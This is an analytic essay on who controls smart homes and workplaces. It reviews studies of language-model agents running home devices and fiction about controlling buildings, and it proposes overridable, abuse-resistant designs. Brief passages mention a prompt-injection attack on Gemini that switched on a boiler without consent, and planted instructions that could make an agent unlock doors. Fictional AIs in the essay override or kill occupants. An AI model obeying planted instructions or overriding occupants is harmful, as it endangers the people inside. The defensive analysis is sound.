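None of the 66 studies put a model at level 4, and only four reached level 3. Neubauer and colleagues attribute this to restraint across the field. They argue that a model with more authority would need safety limits outside its control and a backup controller that works without it. They found neither an enforced safety layer nor independent sensor checks in the current prototypes.

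The boundary between levels 3 and 4 also depends on who is in the building. If an agent lets a bedroom fall to 15°C, a healthy adult can put on a jumper, but the same temperature could endanger a newborn baby. An agent that changes "comfort" settings without data on who is in the room may therefore be making a safety decision.

The review includes only peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026. It leaves out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so its finding does not cover commercial products. One person classified all the studies, and another reviewer might have placed some at different levels.

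Products have already brought level 3 into ordinary homes. *Agents At The Door*, a newsletter article, reports that in September 2026 Google began letting outside agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, control devices in Google Home. Only American subscribers paying $20 a month could use the service. Agents could adjust thermostats and lights, but they couldn't yet create automations, and Google did not let them unlock doors under any circumstances.

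Barring agents from unlocking doors makes sense because a planted instruction could otherwise trick an agent into letting in a burglar. That rule alone wouldn't stop an agent from locking out someone who left without a key.

A household with technical skill can give a model more control than a vendor allows. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent access meant to resemble a privileged Home Assistant user's, though they connected no critical devices. Giving a model the same access in a home with a connected boiler could put it at level 4, even if no company had planned that. The attack on Gemini arguably reached level 4 too, because it turned on a boiler without the resident's approval. No documented product seems to deliberately give a language model unsupervised control of emergency equipment in a home.

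### What simulated devices can show

Most of these studies used simulated devices. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the front door was an entry in a table, and unlocking it only changed that entry. The researchers could therefore ask models to disable carbon monoxide detectors many times without endangering anyone. A simulation gives good evidence of which command a model will send, and it lets researchers test every model in exactly the same situation.

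Simulated tests are weak evidence of what happens after an agent sends a command. A simulated door usually unlocks on command, but a real bolt can jam against a warped frame. The simulation may also leave out a toddler standing beside a window that the agent opens. Researchers also choose the requests, so a failure rate of one in 12 on their list doesn't mean that one in 12 harmful requests in real homes would succeed.

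Simulations also leave out how people react. AdaHome's confirmation step might work when a tester reads every plan but fail when a parent who is cooking approves whatever appears on the screen. Researchers would have to watch families use the system for weeks to measure that.

Neubauer and colleagues found only four pilots among the 66 studies, covering three separate trials, and no system in sustained operation. In the strongest trial, a language model set the temperature in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, using sensor data and feedback from the staff. The model cut energy use by 47.9% when it worked without another control method. But office staff are usually awake and can go home if the room gets too cold, so the trial could not show how such a system would affect a sleeping family.

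## What fiction and critical writing say about buildings that control people

No trial has yet followed a family through years in a software-run house, but fiction writers have imagined such lives for more than a century. They can follow a fault to its final consequences without hurting anyone. A story can isolate a cause that real cases mix with others, though it isn't evidence that the fault will happen.

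### Care that leaves people nothing to do

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about dependence. People live alone in underground rooms where buttons bring food, music or a bed. One of them, Vashti, can leave her room whenever she wants, but she rarely does because direct contact with people and places frightens her. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft without a permit, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back. The authorities then threaten to expel him to the surface, where almost everyone believes nobody can live.

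Later in Forster's "The Machine Stops", the music develops faults, the bathwater smells and the beds stop arriving. People complain, then get used to it. Each worker understands only one part of the Machine, so when the repair equipment breaks down too, nobody can fix it. The Machine stops, and the people underground die. A family that has forgotten how to run its heating by hand has the same problem on a much smaller scale, but it can still phone a heating engineer. A catastrophe like Forster's requires one system that supplies everything and has no backup.

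In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids control people because their orders set no limit on protection. The orders are "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and almost everything people enjoy carries some risk. The humanoids won't let Underhill, a salesman, drive his own car. His daughter gives up the violin because they play it better than she ever will.

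The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, made their orders impossible for anyone to change, including himself, because he feared people would misuse the robots. He tries and fails to destroy the computer that directs them, and they operate on his brain, after which he wakes up cheerful. Underhill, who doesn't want the same operation, assures them he is happy.

Sledge's fear was reasonable, because a power to overrule the system can also be abused, as can happen on a small scale with Google's Admin accounts. But he removed that power altogether, so nobody could correct his mistake. Underhill's answer is also no evidence that the robots are doing well, because they frightened him into giving it. An assessor faces a milder form of this problem when she asks a care home resident whether he is content while the staff who control the door stand nearby.

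### Doors and toasters with terms attached

In Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* (1969), Joe Chip's front door demands five cents before it will let him out. Joe insists that the money is only a tip, but the door refers him to the contract he signed when he bought the apartment, which makes the payment mandatory. He has no coins, so he starts unscrewing the lock with a knife while the door threatens to sue him. Then a visitor arrives and pays from the other side.

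The scene is a joke with a serious point about consent. Joe signed, but presumably when he had coins in his pocket, so his signature is little evidence of what he would accept on a morning when he is broke and needs to get out. A real American exit door that required a coin would generally break the building code, because the coin would serve as a key.

Cory Doctorow's "Unauthorized Bread" (2019) puts an appliance maker in control. Salima, a refugee in Boston, has a toaster that accepts only bread from approved bakers and a dishwasher that accepts only approved dishes. When the toaster's maker goes bankrupt, the toaster stops working. She learns online how to change its software and helps her neighbours do the same. Then the company prepares to return, and she realises that it may detect what they have done, in which case they could lose their homes.

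Smart beds and voice assistants have failed real owners for similar reasons, but an outage or a dispute usually triggered the failure. In Salima's kitchen, the company makes its money from the restriction, so an update would probably not remove it. She also lives on a subsidised floor, and the building's lifts give priority to tenants who pay the market rent. Those richer tenants might never learn that anyone else has to wait, because the lifts work perfectly for them.

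### Machines that follow their instructions

In the children's novel *Danny Dunn and the Automatic House* (1965), by Raymond Abrashkin and Jay Williams, people are trapped for the most ordinary reason, the way the locks were set. Professor Bullfinch builds a "House of the Future" for a science fair and sets its locks to stay shut until he presents it. Danny, two friends and a toddler go in to look around and get locked in. The fair is three days away, and they have only fake food, no telephone and windows that won't break.

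No one in the story means to trap a child. The professor chose a default to protect an empty exhibit, and it stayed in force when someone was inside. A thumb turn on the inside of the door would have let the child out within minutes.

Arkady Martine's *Rose/House* (2023) is about a house that carries out its duties too literally. After the architect Basit Deniau dies, his will leaves his treasures inside a house run by an artificial intelligence, which admits only his estranged former student, for up to seven days a year. The law also requires the house to report a dead body, so it notifies the police that one has been inside for more than 24 hours. The student has been abroad for over a month, and the detective who takes the case isn't allowed in.

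The duty to report and the duty to keep people out don't contradict each other, so the house can obey both and still obstruct the investigation. The family whose two rules locked out a grandfather had the same kind of problem, but they could edit their rules when they got home. In Martine's story, the man who set the terms is dead, so no one can argue with him as they could with a living administrator, even an unreasonable one.

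In Philip Kerr's *Gridiron* (1995), the software running a new office tower in Los Angeles mistakes the people inside for players in a video game. The tower's original program, Abraham, starts writing its own replacement. Programmers delete the replacement, but another program, Ishmael, survives by merging with a video game on the same system. Under the game's rules, Ishmael must kill the players before any of them escapes or time runs out, and it kills most of the people in the building.

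A thermostat that marks an occupied house as empty is also wrong, but a better sensor would fix the error. Ishmael can already locate everyone. It is wrong about what the people are and what it is supposed to do with them, so more cameras would only make it more dangerous.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) starts in a fast-food restaurant where software directs each step of the staff's work through headsets. The software spreads to other employers and lets them share records, so a worker fired from one company can't find work at another. The unemployed end up in free dormitories, and robots turn back anyone who walks too far.

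Warehouse scanners already assign and time individual tasks, so the restaurant is the most realistic part. Brain also describes a far happier society in Australia, where everyone shares in the wealth that machines produce. People there have implants that can take control of their bodies if they are about to commit a violent act. He presents this society as an improvement, and many readers would probably choose it over the dormitories, but the implants give a machine more direct power over a person than anything in the restaurant did.

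### Computers that disappear

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox, gave the best-known hopeful account of such technology in "The Computer for the 21st Century" (1991), where he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He wanted people to use computers without thinking about it, the way they read a street sign. In one of his scenes, a woman called Sal stirs in bed and her alarm clock, which recognises only the words "yes" and "no", asks whether she wants coffee, and she mumbles yes.

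Weiser also warned that rooms full of linked computers could make earlier totalitarian states look mild. His article mentions doors that open only for people with the right badge. He hoped cryptography would do much to protect privacy. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading a badge's signals, but it doesn't help an employee whose badge the administrator has cancelled.

Fifteen years later, in *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas asked how people could control machines they weren't supposed to notice. In a passage Nova quotes, they argued that control takes attention, so a machine under control is no longer "calm", Weiser's term for technology that stays in the background.

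The conflict is less absolute than they suggest. People can ignore a light switch until they want to use it, and Sal controls her coffee while half asleep. But their argument does apply to systems that act without any sign, because people won't try to stop something they haven't noticed.

### Who gets the last word?

*Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007) quotes the original definition of technology paternalism as "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners". Xcel's lockout fits this definition well, since customers owned their thermostats but could not overrule them.

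The word "owners" makes the definition too narrow. A tenant usually doesn't own the lock on her front door, and a man who uses the heating to punish his wife may well own the thermostat. Read literally, the definition covers neither the tenant nor the wife, because in each case the owner can overrule the machine. Spiekermann and Pallas' wider concern, that machines may subdue people, clearly covers both.

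They also asked who the real patrons of technology paternalism would be, since machines only follow the rules that people build into them. They proposed engineers, marketers and the regulators who influence design. That list omits people who appear in later cases, such as a landlord or partner who has the administrator's password and can decide what a device does to someone without having designed, sold or regulated it.

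Kinder and colleagues' main remedy is a "right for the last word", meaning that people should generally be able to overrule a machine's decision. Designers should think very carefully before making an exception. Kinder and colleagues would accept a machine that blocks an action if the action harms other people. That could justify a car that won't start for a drunk driver, but it would not justify a drill that won't run without safety glasses, because the person taking the risk is the one who gets hurt.

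The right is harder to apply when two people share a device. If one wants the bedroom at 21°C and the other wants 16°C, they can't both have the last word. The right also doesn't help someone who doesn't find out in time that the machine has made a decision. Nova imagines a fridge that calls the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened it for two weeks. She has only gone to visit her grandson, but she isn't at home to cancel the call.

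### Two years with a road maintenance company

Kinder and colleagues thought the safety-glasses example was too simple. An injured worker can sue the employer, and a client may require the employer to enforce safety rules, so other people do bear some of the cost. To see how paternalism worked in practice, they spent two years interviewing and observing staff at a large British company that builds and repairs roads.

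They found plenty of paternalism without any new technology. Managers could discipline a worker for not wearing a high-visibility jacket, and workers complained about "nanny culture". But workers also used the safety rules for their own purposes. A two-man crew declined to repair holes in the middle of a road because they would have needed two more men to divert the traffic. Later they filled the same holes themselves, one pouring tarmac while the other watched for cars.

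Managers and road inspectors both appealed to safety when they argued about a planned GPS button, which an inspector would press while standing beside a pothole to record its position. Managers said this would help repair crews find the right hole and spend less time in traffic. One inspector replied that on some roads it was safer to memorise the damage from a moving van and write it down later. The system was accurate only to within ten metres, so a crew might still have to search a 20-metre stretch of road with several holes in it.

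The company had already fitted trackers to its gritting vehicles, partly to prove to clients what work it had done. Managers then used the data to discipline some drivers for speeding, though it also helped one driver by confirming that he had kept to the speed limit before an accident. A control-room employee said that tracking "protects the guys as well", but the crew whose vehicle carried a trial camera believed the company had put it there to watch them. The researchers point out that the company was liable for damage such as broken windscreens, so tracking protected the drivers less than the employee's remark suggests.

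Kinder and colleagues concluded that the systems were far less controlling than the company had intended, and that technology had strengthened an existing paternalism. The first conclusion is less well supported, because the GPS button was still only a plan at the time of the study and they could only predict that inspectors would work around it.

The study is also a limited test of Spiekermann and Pallas' idea, because none of these devices could physically stop anyone. They recorded what people did, and managers decided how to respond. The speeding drivers questioned the data and got an explanation, which they could not have got from an engine that would not start. Some of the workers' freedom also depended on dim screens and inaccurate positioning, so better equipment would remove it.

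### Four dark scenarios

The European research project SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) used fiction more methodically. "Ambient intelligence" was a European name for a vision much like Weiser's. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the researchers planned to write "dark" scenarios to expose the risks of services that would often be invisible to the public.

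*Dark scenarios* (2010) describes how a team of researchers developed its four stories. The team began by reviewing existing studies and scenarios, most of which described how good life would be. After a workshop with outside experts, they outlined the four stories and checked whether the technology in each was probable and whether the press had reported similar events. They then analysed each story's technologies, motives and legal problems, and presented the results at a second workshop.

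These checks can rule out far-fetched ideas, but they don't show how often a plausible one will come true. The press check may also have favoured unusual events, since newspapers are more likely to report a hacked house than a cold one.

The first story has the most about home life. Paul, who works for a security company, gets an intruder alarm from his house while he is out. He can't see live pictures, his son doesn't answer, and the guards who go to check can't get into the system's records. The alarm no longer calls the police automatically, because it had given too many false alerts. Then a message tells him to click a link if he wants his house to work again.

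Meanwhile, his teenage son Ricardo walks into his father's study because a folded carpet kept the automatic door from closing. He fools the iris scanner on his father's computer with a printed picture of his father's eye, gets past the parental controls and spends €200. He has also worked out that the code on the drinks cupboard is his parents' wedding anniversary.

Ricardo's part of the story has proved more realistic than the blackmailer's. Research has since found many people misusing home devices from inside the household. The closest real case to the blackmail is the ransomware attack on the Austrian hotel, in which the attackers didn't take over the locks.

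In the same story, Paul's wife, Maruja, works for a firm that records the sound of its meetings and turns it into minutes. During an important presentation, she accidentally puts an embarrassing advertisement on the big screen and never recovers her composure. The minutes leave out the advertisement because it made no sound. Her boss reads them and decides that she prepared badly, so she will probably be denied the bonus she expected.

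Automatic meeting minutes are now common in offices. A false judgement based on an incomplete record is also realistic, since warehouse scanners can log useful work as idle time.

In the third story, set in 2017, a data company requires its staff to carry location implants and watches them through cameras. Its boardroom door opens only with both a fingerprint and an iris scan. One vice-president has ink on his finger, so the door stays shut even though his iris matches. The president, impatient to start, orders the building's software to let the vice-president in.

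The boardroom also adjusts its temperature to the midpoint of what everyone present likes. Whether that is fair depends on the calculation. If four people like 19°C and one likes 27°C, the midpoint of the range is 23°C, while the average is 20.6°C. Someone had to choose the formula, and that choice affects how much one person with unusual tastes can make everyone else too warm.

Compulsory implants have not become normal at work, perhaps because employers can learn so much from a scanner, a badge or a phone. The office hierarchy is more convincing. The president can override the door, and the company secretary stops the room from recording when the board discusses an embarrassing data theft, but ordinary staff can do neither.

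The other two stories deal less with control at home or at work. In one, an elderly couple live in an alpine village full of sensors and carry health monitors that send alarms to their daughter. After a bus crash, the monitors block her calls to keep them from disrupting the rescue. She knows something has happened to both her parents but can't find out what. Real care alarms are similarly of little use when the person who receives the alert can't respond to it. The fourth story begins on a breakfast television show with a politician who campaigns against personalised profiling.

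### The card and the barrier

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze gave a broader theory in "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990). He argued that older institutions that enclosed people, such as factories and hospitals, were being replaced by a looser kind of control that follows people from place to place and keeps changing its terms. His example came from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where people use an electronic card to raise the barriers that keep them in their apartment, street or neighbourhood. The card might fail on a particular day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier mattered less than the computer tracking where everyone was.

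This describes a modern access system well, because a person whose fob no longer works may find out only when the door stays shut.

But Deleuze was too quick to dismiss the barrier. A door with a lever on the inside can be opened even if the computer has locked it. Tracking can also leave people freer than walls do, as the wristbands did in the Dutch nursing home. Deleuze's example makes it easy to forget how bad enclosure was, though he didn't claim that the new kind of control was always worse.

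### The door-closer

In "Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together" (1988), the French sociologist Bruno Latour examined what people hand over to a very simple machine, the device that pulls a door shut. People often forget to close doors, so the owner can try to train every visitor, pay a porter or fit a door-closer. The closer does the porter's job, but people have to adapt to it. A strong spring slams the door, so people have to hurry through. A hydraulic closer is gentler but needs a firm push, which can shut out a small child or a frail old person.

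Latour argues that designers delegate work to objects, which then require certain behaviour from the people who use them. An owner who has never thought about old people can still exclude them by fitting a stiff door. Similarly, whoever sets a lock to relock after ten seconds also decides how fast a person with a walking stick must move.

Giving an object so large a role may stop people from asking who chose it. Latour could fairly answer that he traces the work back to the people who delegated it. A harder problem for his example is that a door-closer works the same way every day, so visitors can get used to it and someone can measure what it requires of them. The owner of a smart lock can change how it works overnight from another city, after which earlier tests show little about what visitors will face.

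### Whose work the smart home was for

For "A gendered socio-technical construction: the smart house" (1994), the Norwegian sociologist Anne-Jorunn Berg studied early American prototypes and talked to people involved in developing them. The houses could manage lighting, heating, security and entertainment, but their developers had shown little interest in housework, which women mostly did. She argued that the developers had designed for a man much like themselves, who enjoyed technology for its own sake.

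Her argument helps explain why some people become passengers in their own homes. If a system does what interests one partner, that partner has more reason to install it, learn it and keep the administrator's account. The other partner can then end up asking permission to change the heating, even if nobody intended to dominate anyone.

But the prototypes are more than 30 years old, and companies now sell robot vacuum cleaners and connected washing machines. As the road inspectors' habits suggest, a study of designers also can't show what households do with the products. The British survey on smart systems found a real but modest gap between men's and women's self-rated knowledge, and many women run the technology in their homes. Automating the laundry would address Berg's complaint about housework, but it wouldn't give the second partner an administrator's account.

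### Does the building decide?

The machines in these eight stories seldom invent their own reasons to confine people, even though a talking door makes a more entertaining opponent than a contract clause. Joe's door enforces a contract, Salima's toaster protects a company's income, and Deniau's house carries out his will. The humanoids go much further than Sledge wanted, but they are still following his orders. Only Ishmael takes on a purpose that nobody gave it.

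The documented cases are even more one-sided. A utility in Colorado locked thermostats, staff in a care home locked the ward, and abusive partners changed door codes. In other cases a bolt jammed or an update failed, and nobody intended the result. *Danny Dunn* resembles those accidents more closely than *Gridiron* resembles any real case. Learning controllers have made rooms too cold, but none seems to have locked someone in on its own.

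That record can't rule out a future Ishmael, because few people have given a capable agent lasting control over the doors of an occupied building. But it suggests that readers who learn about smart homes from fiction will worry about the wrong opponent. Most of the eight stories set people against a machine or a company, and none is about a man who turns off the heating from his phone to punish his wife. In many of the worst real cases, the opponent was someone the victim had lived with.

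## Designing homes and workplaces that occupants can overrule

A manufacturer can't know whether the person who installs its products will be considerate or abusive, so it needs safeguards that help an ordinary household without giving an abuser more power. The most basic safeguard is a control that anyone in the room can use without an account.

### A dial that still works

Any actuator that could trap people or leave them dangerously hot or cold needs a physical override. A thumb turn on a door lock provides one, but a smart thermostat's dial may not, as Xcel Energy's customers found. A manufacturer could add a small separate circuit that reads the dial, switches the boiler on or off, and ignores other commands for a few hours after someone turns the dial.

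The circuit would raise the price, and people would sometimes leave the heating on by mistake. Ending the override after four hours would waste less energy, but someone with flu could then wake up in a cold room, whereas a twelve-hour override would last through the night.

An override also needs maintenance. A lock's motor draws more current when the bolt sticks, so the lock could warn the household before the thumb turn becomes too stiff to use.

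A pause button on the scanner would let warehouse workers overrule the system by stopping the clock without having to give a reason. Some workers would overuse it. An employer could limit the total paused minutes per shift, but a tight limit would bring back the pressure that the button was meant to remove. At a door with a camera or badge reader, a receptionist could overrule the system by letting in someone it has wrongly rejected.

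People tend to like a service more when they feel in control of it. In *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, Spiekermann reports research with about 4,000 people on imagined services, such as a smart fridge and a car that adapts its own speed. In all three scenarios in her main analysis, people who felt more in control liked the service more. They were also more willing to buy the fridge, the only product for which she measured this. In an earlier survey she cites, about 46% of respondents favoured a speed limiter that drivers could switch off, while about 35% favoured one that made speeding impossible.

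People may want control over a room's temperature even if having it doesn't make them more comfortable. The wall sliders in *Genie* could change the temperature by only 1°F (0.6°C), so someone who wanted her office 2°C warmer could get little more than a quarter of that. A dial with a wider range could help her but make a colleague in a shared office too hot. To separate the benefit of control from the benefit of a better temperature, researchers would need to compare staff at the same temperature with and without a working dial.

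### Running without a server

A device that stores its own rules and door codes can keep working when the internet fails, the maker closes or a vendor suspends the account. The household loses remote access and perhaps voice control, but it can usually manage without them for a day.

Someone who has lost the right to enter may still be able to open a lock that stores codes locally. If an administrator cancels a code remotely while the lock is offline, the lock will keep accepting it until it reconnects. The household therefore needs a way to delete codes at the lock itself. A device that never connects also misses security updates.

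### Who turned the heating down?

*Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), a guide by technologists at IBM, describes a fictional couple, Rob and Angus. Rob sets the heating to 22°C, and Angus keeps turning it down to 17°C from his phone. The thermostat doesn't show that Angus changed it, so Rob starts to wonder whether he only imagined setting it to 22°C. The guide recommends showing who last changed the temperature and when, and providing a manual override.

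A useful log would also show whether each command came from the dial, an app, an automation or an outside company, but this can be hard to find out. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app on Samsung's smart-home platform, which did not identify the automation that had changed a device. Their app could only label both automated changes and those made by hand "Triggered by an automation or manually", which would not have helped Rob.

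eSafety lists other safety features that many smart devices lack, such as a sign that a sensor is active and an easily accessible list of everyone with access. It also cites research on the web and app portals that manage such devices. These often failed to alert users to login attempts, so an abuser could log in and change permissions secretly.

Logs also create a risk because someone can steal them. During their study, Zeng and Roesner misconfigured a firewall and a database, which may have exposed participants' log data and hashed (scrambled) passwords. They fixed the problem within 24 hours of discovering it and believe no one targeted the participants. Keeping logs on the device and deleting them after a few months would leave less to steal.

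### Limits that software can't exceed

A limit outside the main control program can protect people from a badly chosen goal, a faulty sensor or a hostile command. Suppose the thermostat's separate circuit accepts automatic and remote settings only between 18°C and 26°C. If the software asks for a temperature T, the circuit applies

max(18, min(26, T))

The optimiser that let a room settle at 15°C in the earlier example would now have to keep it at 18°C. A utility could still raise the set point on a hot afternoon, but only to 26°C (79°F). The dial can have a wider range, because the person turning it can feel the result.

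The lower limit wastes energy when nobody is home. If each degree costs 10 pence an hour, as in that example, holding 18°C instead of 15°C through an eight-hour working day costs an extra £2.40. The software could relax the limit whenever the house seemed empty, but that would leave a sleeping person unprotected if the sensors missed them. Letting people reduce the limit by hand as they leave for a holiday would be safer.

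The circuit limits the setting and can't guarantee the temperature. A house with a broken boiler will still get cold.

### How long should a house wait for an answer?

A system can ask before it does something serious, but in an emergency the person who should answer may be unconscious. Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025), in *The House That Saves Me?*, studied this problem in a tiny house on the campus of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The house had motorised windows and a motorised sliding door that people could also open by hand. The researchers asked 48 people aged 18 to 32, nearly all students, to sort 200 coloured cubes. They interrupted the participants with four simulated warnings, about a nearby gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry soil in a flowerpot.

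Each participant used one of three versions of the system. One only recommended actions. Another gave the person 30 seconds to cancel before it acted. The most automatic version acted at once but generally let the person stop or undo the action.

Participants wanted more automation during warnings than in everyday life, but 37 of the 48 did not want a fully autonomous home even then. Their sense of control depended partly on whether they agreed with the action. During the gas leak, the system closed the windows and door, and people felt more in control if it acted at once than if they had 30 seconds to cancel. During the heat warning, it opened them, and people preferred the chance to cancel. Several pressed the button to stop or undo the action.

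Interviews with 16 people aged 19 to 67, who watched videos of the system, help explain the difference. One worried that opening up the house would let in hot air, and another saw it as a security risk. Some also disliked the plan to switch off the lights in a power cut, because sudden darkness could make someone fall.

Henkel and colleagues also asked the 16 participants how long a house should wait before acting without consent. The median answer was 7.5 seconds for closing the windows in a suspected fire, two minutes for turning on sprinklers, and 24 hours for buying a new air filter when the air was poor. Participants generally thought the purchase should require consent.

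A simple calculation can explain this pattern. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the harm that acting at once prevents if it is real, and C the damage that acting causes if it is false. Acting at once is better than waiting when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

If B is 100 and the harm from closing a window by mistake is 1, the system should close it whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1%. If the harm from soaking the furniture by mistake is 50, the system should wait unless the chance is above about 33%.

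Most interviewees said that unwanted actions would make them uneasy or annoyed, though one thought they would make her feel safer by showing that the system was ready. Some expected to lose trust in the system. Interviewees would tolerate mistakes with lights or ventilation more often than mistakes with sprinklers or calls to the emergency services. One person had lived in a dormitory where automatic shutters woke them at six every morning.

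Automatically undoing a mistake can also cause trouble. If the system closes the doors after a gas alarm and detects that night that the alarm was false, reopening them could leave a sleeping family exposed. One interviewee suggested allowing automatic reversal only within the first hour.

Eight interviewees preferred a system that acts unless someone cancels, and five preferred one that asks for approval each time. The others struggled to choose. One wondered what would happen if a seven-year-old son gave consent.

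These studies were small, their participants were in no danger, and the first group was unusually comfortable with technology. The 30-second version in the laboratory started its countdown only after a button press, so it could not have helped an unconscious person. The version in the videos started the countdown by itself.

### Permissions in seven Seattle homes

Confirmation also depends on who is allowed to answer. Zeng and Roesner's app offered far more choice than Google's Admin and Member levels. It gave each person the role of admin, child or guest, and only admins could change the permissions. A household could also stop someone from using a device unless they were at home or near it, which the app checked by detecting their phone with Bluetooth beacons. Another setting let a child use a restricted device while an authorised person was nearby. Anyone the app blocked could send a request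 to a more privileged user's phone.

Seven Seattle-area households with 19 participants used the app for about a month between October 2018 and January 2019. They included couples, roommates and families. Most tried the restrictions for a few days and then chose the least restrictive settings. Only one household, made up of three roommates, kept any restrictions. Each roommate could control only her own bedroom light, and none of them tried to use another's.

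Most participants trusted one another enough not to need rules. They also valued remote control, because they forgot to turn off lights far more often than anyone misused them. But one woman gave her husband a child's permissions after he accidentally connected some devices several times and caused confusion. That may suit a happy couple, but an abuser could use the same setting to keep his partner from changing anything.

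The same woman wanted her nanny to control the devices only while she was in the house, but never added her because setting up the app was too much trouble. In another home, a participant's mother-in-law used an Amazon Echo speaker instead of the app. The speaker bypassed all the restrictions because the platform let it control every device without checking who was talking.

More flexible rules also made the app harder to use. The location setting began with three options for each device. Participants asked to set it separately for each person, which multiplied the number of options by the number of people in the household. A home with 14 devices and five people would have 210 options instead of 42.

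Fourteen participants kept notifications on for every device, and some found them useful for home security or for checking that automations had run. One complained of getting four notifications each time somebody came through the front door. If that happened ten times a day, there would be 40 notifications, and one about a changed permission would be easy to miss among them.

Zeng and Roesner recruited people interested in smart homes and did not design the app to stop an abuser. Their results suggest that people who trust one another will rarely use detailed restrictions, but can't show what would help people who don't trust one another. One of their proposals, which could help both groups, is to give anyone near a device basic control of it without logging in, as with a light switch. This would have suited the nanny and the mother-in-law, and it would let a woman turn the heating up even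 if her partner had the only account.

A couple could also be equal administrators, so that neither partner holds the only administrator account. But if either can remove the other, whoever acts first takes control. If removal requires both to agree, a man who has moved out can refuse and keep watching the doorbell camera.

### When an abuser uses the safeguard

An abuser who lives in the house can turn the dial back down after his partner turns it up. The override still helps, because he can't change the setting while he is away from the house. It doesn't help someone who is too afraid to touch the dial.

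The Seattle app's request feature could do harm in an abusive home, since it would show the abuser what his partner wanted and when. Zeng and Roesner also suggested an "Are you sure?" message when someone remotely controls a device that affects people in the room. The message might stop a thoughtless user, but someone who intends the harm would press yes. Asking the person in the room would be a better safeguard.

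Burne James and colleagues organise their advice under five principles:

1. Design for a diverse range of users, with a diverse team.
2. Help people make informed choices about their privacy.
3. Build secure products that collect only necessary data.
4. Use notifications and records to counter gaslighting, in which an abuser makes someone doubt their own memory.
5. Make the product easy for everyone to understand, whatever their technical confidence.

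The second and fourth principles can conflict. The guide's checklist for designers includes notifying all users about changes to shared devices. But in one of its examples, Alex secretly buys clothes through a shared shopping account, the app notifies his abusive partner, and she restricts his access to money for a week. The guide acknowledges the conflict and recommends letting users decide what to share, but this gives little protection to someone whose partner can demand to see their settings.

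A fixed rule could help more, with the thermostat recording every remote command under the sender's name but not recording changes people make at the dial. Rob would see that Angus had turned the heating down from his phone, and Angus could not use the log to find out when Rob was at home. Angus might still be able to tell that Rob was at home if his app shows the current temperature setting. He could also turn the dial himself and deny it, but only while he is at home.

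A reset button requires a similar compromise. In another of the guide's fictional cases, Sue sets up a smart speaker for her partner, Jessica. After Jessica gets a restraining order, Sue is still logged in and plays threatening messages through the speaker. A button that removed every account would let Jessica stop this without Sue's password. An abuser could use the same button to remove a partner, but while both live there, the partner could press it again and rejoin. Once one of them has left, the person still in the home has the advantage. That is usually right, but a victim who has fled could lose access to evidence. A reset therefore shouldn't erase the log, and victims should be able to copy it before they leave.

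A reset also alerts the abuser, because his app stops working, and this could provoke him. The device could have a switch that cuts off remote access and makes it appear offline, as if the Wi-Fi had failed. This might give a victim a private evening, though an abuser would become suspicious if the Wi-Fi seemed to fail every time she was alone.

Some safeguards that protect people from strangers could harm them in a shared home. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), a study with young Chinese women living alone, proposes a "home alone at night" mode that would tighten checks at the front door, keep doorstep video for longer and make it quicker to call for help. This makes sense for a woman who lives alone, but in a couple's home, a man could switch it on while his partner was out and make it harder for her to get back in.

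Exits that always open may endanger someone with dementia, and better equipment can't fully resolve this conflict between freedom and safety. An exit alarm or a fenced garden can replace some locks, but a carer at home may sleep through the alarm, and many homes have no garden.

If a household needs to keep someone in, it shouldn't be able to do so with an ordinary app setting, because an abuser could use that setting on anyone. Someone outside the household should have to approve the arrangement, the approval should expire, and the door should still open in a fire. Getting and renewing approval would be slow and tiring for an honest carer, but locking up an adult is serious enough to justify the delay.

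Burne James and colleagues warn designers against trying to rescue victims of domestic abuse. A system that automatically reported suspected abuse to the police could take that decision away from the victim and make the abuse worse. The authors say they are not specialists in domestic abuse, and their guide includes no test of whether following it reduces harm.

Designers can look for potential abuse before they sell a product. *Security Through Care* (Slupska, 2021) adapts four questions from ordinary security work. Designers ask what they are building, how someone could use it for abuse, how to prevent that, and whether their analysis was good enough. To answer the last question, they have to keep monitoring how people misuse the product. *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Brown, Harkin and Tanczer, 2024) examines how abusers could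 misuse 13 connected devices and concludes that manufacturers could reduce the opportunities at low cost.

### One lock and one thermostat

Suppose two adults share a flat. The front door has a motorised deadbolt with a keypad, an ordinary key and a thumb turn that moves the bolt without the motor. Each adult has a key and a private code. The thermostat has a dial with its own circuit, and accepts automatic and remote settings only between 18°C and 26°C. Each device keeps a 90-day log of remote commands that anyone can read on the device but nobody can edit.

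| Event | Lock | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | The bolt stays where it is. The thumb turn works inside and the key works outside. A 9-volt battery held against the lock powers the keypad. | A battery preserves the settings and the log. Heating that needs mains power stops, then resumes at the previous setting. |
| Network loss | Keys and stored codes still work, but nobody can operate the lock remotely. | The dial and schedule still work. Any remote change ends after one hour without a connection. |
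| Disputed command | No command can disable the thumb turn or the keys. A remote request to unlock sounds a chime, and anyone inside has 30 seconds to refuse it. | The latest setting on the dial overrides all other commands for 12 hours. |
| Departing household member | Someone inside holds down a button for ten seconds to delete all codes and remote accounts, then creates new ones. A locksmith changes the cylinder. | The same kind of button removes all remote accounts. People in the flat add their phones again at the device. |

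The key is there partly to stop an abuser from misusing the reset. If he deletes all the codes while his partner is at work, she can still get in with her key. To shut her out, he would have to change the cylinder, as he would with an ordinary lock. But a man who has just moved out may still have a key, so his partner isn't safe from him until the locksmith comes. A lock without a key would keep him out sooner, but he could also use it to lock her out in ten seconds.

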